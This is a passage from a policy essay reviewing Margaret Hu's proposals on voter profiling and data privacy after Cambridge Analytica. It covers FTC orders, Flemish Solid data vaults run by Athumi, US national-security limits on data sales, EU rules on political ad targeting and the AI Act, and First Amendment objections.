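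Hu's best reply is that a regulator can borrow from due process without proving a constitutional violation. Congress gave people the right to see and correct the credit reports that private companies compile about them, and it did not have to find a constitutional violation first. She could add that the profile itself is the injury. *Big Data Blacklisting* (Hu, 2016) discusses Supreme Court cases that leave room for a constitutional right to informational privacy. But in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) the Court only assumed that such a right exists, and two justices rejected it.

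The reply is a better argument for giving voters access to their files than for giving them a hearing. In one of Hu's examples, officials in Muscogee County, Georgia, tried to remove 700 people from the voter rolls as convicted felons, using a program that matched only names. More than a third of the 700 called to say the letter they had received was a mistake. Notice worked there because people know whether they have a felony conviction, and records can confirm it.

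A personality score is much harder to dispute. A voter could take a personality test and send in the result, but that would give the company better data for persuading her. For most people, a right to deletion would be more useful than a right to correction.

### Hearings for 30 million people

Even a good procedure for individual complaints may not suit a harm spread across an electorate. If 1% of the 30 million profiled voters contested their scores, somebody would have to decide 300,000 disputes. Most people would never contest their scores, and those who did would mainly correct their own files. Rival campaigns would still be unable to respond to advertisements they never saw.

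Individual requests can produce public benefits, though. Carroll's complaint led to a regulator's order and a prosecution, and his spreadsheet was rare evidence of the firm's internal profile of a voter. Hu wrote of due process-type "inquiries" as well as protections, and those inquiries could include an investigation of the whole system. Citron and Pasquale's proposal for regulators to test scoring systems would suit this purpose better than hearings. The Facebook order already provides for an outside assessor, and a future order could require the assessor to sample the scores, measure their errors and publish the results. That order would need the benchmarks that Chopra found missing in 2019.

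### What the FTC can order

The commissioners disagreed about how far the agency's powers went. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) defended the settlement she had voted for and said the law requires relief to be tied to the violations in the complaint. In her view, Congress should decide what data companies may collect and how they may use it. She added that concerns about Facebook's part in elections fell outside the case, which complicates a proposal to protect people as voters.

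Chopra pointed to the FTC's Rule 3.72(b), which lets the agency require a company to show why an existing order against it should not change. After a hearing, the agency can impose new limits on how the company collects and uses data. The company can appeal to a federal court.

A duty to give notice would probably pass Wilson's test. If a company has misled people about who can get their data, telling them who got it is an obvious remedy. A right to contest a personality score is less closely related to that deception. A company could still agree to such a right in a settlement, since settlements often go beyond what a court would impose. TechFreedom objects to making policy this way because it lets the FTC regulate through bargains without clear rules from Congress.

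These bargains also leave large gaps. An order binds only a company that the FTC has caught doing something else wrong. If that company ignores a voter's request, the FTC can enforce the order, but the voter generally cannot. Because the FTC Act exempts nonprofits, an order could probably bind Facebook or a consultancy but not many of the political groups that hire them. Wilson asked Congress to end that exemption.

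Legislation would fill most of these gaps, but it might also disappoint. Chopra noted that the credit reporting market still caused people a lot of trouble nearly fifty years after Congress gave them rights over their files. He blamed the business model, in which the people in the files are not the customers.

### Hu's earlier doubts about procedure

Hu had given reasons to doubt that notice and a hearing would be enough. Her *Big Data Blacklisting* is about government databases that help decide who may work, vote or fly. It contrasts procedural due process, which requires fair steps such as notice and a hearing, with substantive due process, which requires government to have a good enough reason for taking away someone's liberty, even if the steps are fair.

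Hu argued that substantive due process was a better answer than procedural due process to government programmes that screen people by database. Someone who brings a procedural challenge accepts that the government may screen people this way and disputes only whether it did so fairly. Hu also thought that black-box systems undermine procedural due process, because people often get no meaningful notice and cannot examine the algorithm or data used against them.

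Her account of E-Verify, a federal system that employers use to check whether someone may legally work, shows how this happens. A worker whose details do not match can contest the result and has eight federal working days to contact the government. That right was little use to Jessica St. Pierre, a US citizen in Florida, because nobody could tell her what the error was. She lost her job after the mismatch and was unemployed for three months. She later learned, with help from a legal group, that the employer had apparently typed two spaces after her surname.

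A voter disputing a score computed from hundreds of Facebook likes would be worse off than St. Pierre, since there may be no single error to find. Hu may have returned to procedure in 2020 because her subject had shifted from government programmes to private companies, which *Big Data Blacklisting* deliberately left out.

The two positions are compatible if "due process-type inquiries" include asking whether a company should be profiling people at all. An order could then forbid a firm to infer people's personalities from their data without their consent, and require it to tell people about the profiles it may lawfully keep. Hu's position would then be close to that of Chopra, who wanted firm limits on data collection. But this is a generous reading of her abstract, and Wilson's objection would apply in full to such an order.

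### Orders since 2019

A federal judge approved the Facebook settlement in April 2020. In May 2023 the FTC began the kind of proceeding Chopra had recommended. It proposed to bar Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, from profiting from data on users under 18, and to stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied with the order. Meta went to court to block the proceeding. The proposal would have restricted the company's business more than the 2019 terms did, but it would not have required anyone to tell voters about their scores.

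The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is much closer to Hu's idea. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that staff followed, searched or publicly accused people whom the system had wrongly matched. The settlement banned the chain for five years from using facial recognition for security. If Rite Aid runs a similar biometric system afterwards, it must tell people when it enrols them in the database and when it acts against them because of a match. It must also investigate their complaints and answer in writing.

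The FTC can therefore get a company to give people notice and a way to complain, at least if the company agrees to settle. But Rite Aid's customers had a much stronger claim than a profiled voter does, because employees had mistakenly confronted them in public.

An FTC case from December 2024 involved an injury more like the voter's. The agency accused Gravy Analytics, a data broker, of unfairly selling inferences about people's political activities and other sensitive matters, which it had drawn from their phones' movements. The FTC treated selling these inferences as a harm in itself. The remedy relied mainly on deleting data and restricting its use, and the people concerned got no hearing.

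## Data privacy as national security, and the rules on political targeting

David Carroll had a legal right to see his file and a regulator on his side, but SCL still did not give him all of it. *National Security and Federalizing Data Privacy Infrastructure for AI Governance* (Hu, Behar and Ottenheimer, 2024) cites his case as evidence that rights over data achieve little when the data is scattered. Someone who buys groceries and shoes leaves separate records with the shops, a payment service and a loyalty scheme. To use her rights, she would have to remember each company, write to each one, and take their word for what they had deleted.

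The authors propose data privacy infrastructure, meaning shared technical systems through which people can see and control who uses their personal data. They suggest that governments treat it as critical infrastructure, alongside electricity and water. In 2020 Hu had looked to a consumer protection agency that acts against one company at a time. The 2024 proposal would rebuild how a whole country stores personal data, and the authors justify it mainly on national security grounds.

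### From the voter to national defence

Hu and her co-authors trace that justification to 2016. Foreign interference in that year's election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal made people aware that others could use social media and personal data against elections. In January 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security classed election systems, such as voting machines and registration databases, as critical infrastructure. The authors ask whether the systems that hold citizens' data should be classed the same way. The label alone would achieve little, since it mainly gives operators a better claim to federal help with security.

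In her Senate testimony of November 2023, Hu had already warned that foreign and domestic adversaries were using psychological operations to change how people think about government. She predicted that "cognitive manipulation" would be "a cornerstone of a new chapter of the Cold War", and that weaknesses in generative AI would make it worse. She did not estimate how well such manipulation works, and in experiments, tailoring messages to individuals has added little to their effect.

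The two events of 2016 also had less in common than the essay implies. Cambridge Analytica sold its services to American campaigns. The Russian operation on Facebook bought more than 3,500 advertisements for about $100,000, according to Robert Mueller's 2019 report. Facebook estimated that the operation's accounts may have reached 126 million people, largely through ordinary posts. Giving Americans control of their personal data would have done little to limit the spread of posts that anyone could read and share.

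### What a pod would have stopped

The technology in the essay is Solid, an open specification developed by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. It separates apps from the data they use. Each person has a "pod", or data vault, and a company that wants some of her data requests it from the pod instead of building its own file. She decides whether to agree, and for what purpose. The pod logs who read or changed which data, when, with which app, and whether she had consented. If she later withdraws consent, the system notifies the company that it may no longer use the data for that purpose.

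Cambridge Analytica's project is a good test of this design, because the FTC and the ICO documented most of its steps.

| Step | What a pod would have changed |
|---|---|
| Survey-takers connect their Facebook accounts | Most would probably still have agreed, but the log would have shown the app taking their Facebook User IDs |
| The app collects their friends' likes | Each friend would have had to consent |
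| Kogan's model turns likes into personality scores | Nothing directly, because the model runs on the company's own computers |
| SCL matches the scores to voter records | Nothing, because SCL already had the voter records |
| A campaign chooses an advertisement for each group | Nothing |

The second row matters most. Without the friends, Kogan would have had at most about 270,000 people to score, less than 1% of the 30 million he ended up with. But that assumes Facebook stored its users' likes only in their pods. Facebook records likes while running its service and has strong commercial reasons to keep them, and a pod that held only a second copy would have protected nobody. Facebook also blocked this route without pods when it ended apps' access to friends' data.

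The log would have helped with the first row, because a suspicious participant could have used it to check the app's promise of anonymity and then withdrawn her consent. But by then the company could have copied her data and trained its model on it. A notice of withdrawal does not delete data from someone else's server, so it works only if the company complies or a regulator forces it to.

Pods do the least to address the part of the process that worried Hu in 2020, because a company can compute a voter's neuroticism score itself without ever passing it through the voter's pod. Hu and colleagues write that, in theory, vaults could let people understand "whether and how they are being profiled". However, the logs they describe record access to data, and they do not explain how a conclusion drawn on another computer would get into a log. A law could require companies to deposit their scores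 in people's pods, which would amount to the duty of notice Hu proposed earlier, with the pod as a more convenient place to deliver the notice.

### Flanders, three years on

The essay's case study is Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In December 2022 its parliament passed a decree allowing the government to set up a public company, now called Athumi, to run a system of vaults for 6.5 million people. The company launched in May 2023. Belga News Agency's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi* reported that Athumi would supply the technology while an existing identity app, itsme, dealt with the public. In one early pilot, the employment agency Randstad would let job-seekers keep their diplomas in a vault. Computable reported that the government put in €20 million and expected the company to break even by 2026.

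Athumi did not meet that timetable. Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) summarises an October 2026 article in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, which reported that the company had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions in start-up capital, and that its losses were growing. Athumi does run other services. Flemish municipalities have had to handle the paperwork for deaths digitally since January 2026, and a document from Stad Gent, the city of Ghent, names Athumi as the company responsible for the platform. The platform is useful for administration, but it doesn't show that citizens can control what companies do with their data.

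Meanwhile, suppliers that most residents have never heard of still keep their own copies of people's data. In November 2026 an attacker broke into Inovim, which supplies recycling and other software to Flemish local authorities, and put the stolen data up for sale. The breach may affect up to 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities, according to The Brussels Times' *Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* (2026). Hu and her co-authors hoped vaults would make these separate copies unnecessary. The breach supports their view of the problem, though the vaults are not yet in place.

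The decree's protection against profiling is also narrow. Article 28 forbids Athumi to use the data it processes to profile people or make automated decisions about them. Hu and colleagues presume that other companies in the system may still do both. They suggest that profiling could be useful to Athumi later, for instance for safety and security, once the public trusts the system. This is surprising because Hu had warned at length in *Big Data Blacklisting* about governments that screen their citizens by database.

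Athumi's purposes are mixed as well. Its mission, as stated in its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), is to make more data more usable for more companies. A business can share data more widely and still give people more control over it, but the two aims will sometimes conflict, and a company under pressure to break even has a reason to favour wider sharing.

The authors rightly acknowledge that much of the Flemish decree repeats the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and that national security was not necessarily a motive for it. They say that whether other countries should copy the model needs further study, once someone can assess how well the vaults work. As of late 2026, that is still not possible.

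The claims about how pods perform come largely from people with an interest in them. Berners-Lee founded Inrupt to promote Solid commercially, and the essay's first page discloses that Ottenheimer was the company's vice president of trust and digital ethics at the time. The essay's account of revocable consent and access logs relies on a post that Behar, a privacy and human rights lawyer, wrote for Inrupt's blog. Vlerick's *A Flemish Data Utility Company* reports that Berners-Lee advised the Flemish government, which chose Inrupt as a supplier. These interests don't make the design a bad one, but the delays in Flanders are a reason to want independent tests.

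### The alliance of privacy and security

American policy has moved some way towards Hu's view that privacy is a matter of security, but it has done so by restricting who may buy data. In February 2024 President Biden ordered limits on bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern" such as China. Hu and colleagues welcomed the order as a sign that the government now saw privacy as a core security priority.

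They cited a much less enthusiastic early analysis by Peter Swire, a privacy scholar at Georgia Tech, and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy. In *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security*, Swire and Sacks (2024) expected the order to do little against a determined government. China could make many small purchases below the threshold for a bulk sale, or buy through a company that looked American or from a buyer in a third country. It could also infer sensitive facts from data the order did not cover. Swire and Sacks thought broader privacy and cybersecurity protections would work better, and noted that brokers were selling the detailed movements of US military personnel for a few cents a person.

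The restrictions have since multiplied, as Swire described in IAPP's *Personal data as a dual-use technology*. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, which the FTC enforces, bars data brokers from supplying sensitive data on Americans to anyone controlled by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A Justice Department rule, which became final in January 2025, adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list and applies above set amounts, such as precise locations for 1,000 devices or health data on 10,000 people. It covers data even after a company has removed the names or encrypted it. It can also apply to an ordinary website whose tracking code passes visitors' data to a social media app owned by a company from one of these countries.

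Neither measure would have stopped Cambridge Analytica. Kogan worked in Britain and sold his scores to a British company, and Britain is on neither list. The data would also have been a poor fit for the Justice Department rule, which covers genomes, fingerprints, health, location, finances and certain identifiers. ChinaTalk's *DOJ vs Data Espionage*, an interview with the department's Devin DeBacker, includes the remark that "regulating expressive data is not the goal". Facebook likes are expressive data, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that liking a candidate's page is a form of speech.

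Swire and Sacks (2026) describe these measures as one development in their later article, *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology*. They argue that US law now treats personal data for the first time as a "dual-use" technology, one with both military and civilian uses, as it has long treated some hardware. At a webinar on the article, Swire placed himself between "recognizing national security risks and worrying about overregulation". The summary in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology* (2025) shows that his fellow panellists disagreed about which was the greater danger. Alex Joel of American University supported a trusted group of democracies that share data freely, and thought that a country that restricts risky foreign investment should also restrict risky foreign purchases. Anupam Chander of Georgetown objected that national security could "swallow up nearly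 all modern trade", since almost every product now has a chip and every phone has apps.

Chander develops the worry in a later article, *The National Security Internet* (2026). He observes that governments once built national firewalls to keep information out and now build them to keep data in. Some demand that local companies store data on local servers. Hu and colleagues share his dislike of a divided internet and present pods as a way to avoid one. Yet they also describe China's combination of legal and technical control as a possible strategic advantage, without discussing at any length how that control affects the privacy of people in China.

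A deeper problem for the alliance is that security services and citizens want different things from privacy. Slides on Swire's work from the law firm Alston & Bird describe the new rules as regulating data for national security and "not protecting individual rights". An American cannot use the rules to see her own file, and they leave her government free to look at it. Swire and Sacks say US security benefits when American companies hold the world's data, partly because US agencies can then get lawful access to it. Hu and her co-authors warn about foreign adversaries buying personal data, but the news report they cite has a headline about US intelligence agencies buying Americans' data.

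Still, the two aims sometimes coincide. In 2025 Hu testified to a House committee about the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers. DNA is an obvious concern for counterintelligence, and the customers had their own reasons to care who bought the company. Their relatives did too, because a genetic profile reveals something about family members who never sent in a sample, much as the people who took Kogan's survey exposed friends who had never seen it.

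### Europe regulates the targeting itself

The European Union addresses the problem more directly through Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, and covers the use of personal data to target political advertising online. Advertisers may use only data collected from the person being targeted, and only with that person's explicit consent to its use specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not use profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as religion, health or political opinions. Each advertisement must carry a label and lead to a notice of who paid for it and whether it was targeted. People who are targeted must also be able to learn the main criteria used to select them.

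Cambridge Analytica would have broken these rules in several ways. The friends' likes had not been collected from the friends themselves, and nobody had agreed to political use of their data. The anxious voter in the earlier example would have learned that the campaign had targeted her and on what basis, but she would not have gained a hearing to contest her score. The rules cover only advertising, so a campaign that used the same score to decide which doors to knock on would be subject only to general data protection law.

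The largest platforms responded by leaving the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta announced the same in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. This ended most paid political microtargeting in the EU on Facebook, the platform at the centre of the scandal, so the public would learn little from the notices there. Campaigns also had more reason to rely on unpaid posts, which a platform's algorithm distributes by its own criteria. New parties probably lose most from this, because they have few followers.

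Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A truthful advertisement about burglars would be hard to fit under that ban, even if a model selected anxious people to see it. A related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers age, disability and social or economic situation, but not personality.

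The second provision classes AI systems meant to influence elections or how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. It exempts tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A profiling firm could argue that only campaign staff see its scores. Regulators have not had to answer that argument yet, because an amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

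### The First Amendment objection

The United States has nothing comparable. The American Privacy Rights Act, the main attempt at a general federal privacy law in 2024, never reached a vote in the full House. State laws give many people a right to see data that businesses hold on them, but these laws vary, and many exempt nonprofits. The gaps Hu identified in 2020 therefore mostly remain. No federal law gives American voters the right to know that a campaign's consultants have scored their personalities, or to see or dispute the scores. The new limits on foreign sales don't apply when the buyer is an American campaign.

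Copying the European rules would raise First Amendment problems. American law protects political speech most strongly, and choosing whom to address is part of speaking. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to market to those doctors. Vermont had called the law a privacy measure, but the Court noted that many others could still use the records and concluded that the state had singled out marketing because of its message. A law restricting personal data only in political advertising would face the same objection, and would burden speech that courts protect more strongly than drug marketing.

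Defenders of regulation reply that a rule about data is not a rule about speech. A campaign barred from buying a voter's neuroticism score could still say anything it liked about burglars. *Sorrell* leaves some room for this argument, because the Court indicated that a broader privacy law with only narrow exceptions would have been a different case. The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 also supports it. The justices upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, relying on the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users from China. They did not need to decide whether fear of Chinese influence over the videos would have been enough. But they stressed that the ruling was narrow, and it concerned a foreign adversary rather than a domestic campaign.

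Courts have sometimes found it hard to separate data from speech. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) explains that when President Trump tried to ban TikTok downloads in 2020, a federal court held that he had exceeded his emergency powers, partly because the data users transmitted counted as "personal communications". The court was interpreting a statute, not the First Amendment, but the same difficulty would arise over a database of likes.

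A general law requiring consent before any company passes on personal data would therefore stand a better chance than a ban on political microtargeting. Pods fit the reply well because they control access to data without restricting messages. Other parts of the 2024 essay do not fit it, such as the discussion of Nazi radio propaganda, where Hu and colleagues call restrictions on extremist speech "an important safeguard of democracy". Such restrictions target speech itself, and in the United States they would need a much stronger defence than any that Hu and colleagues offer for data vaults.
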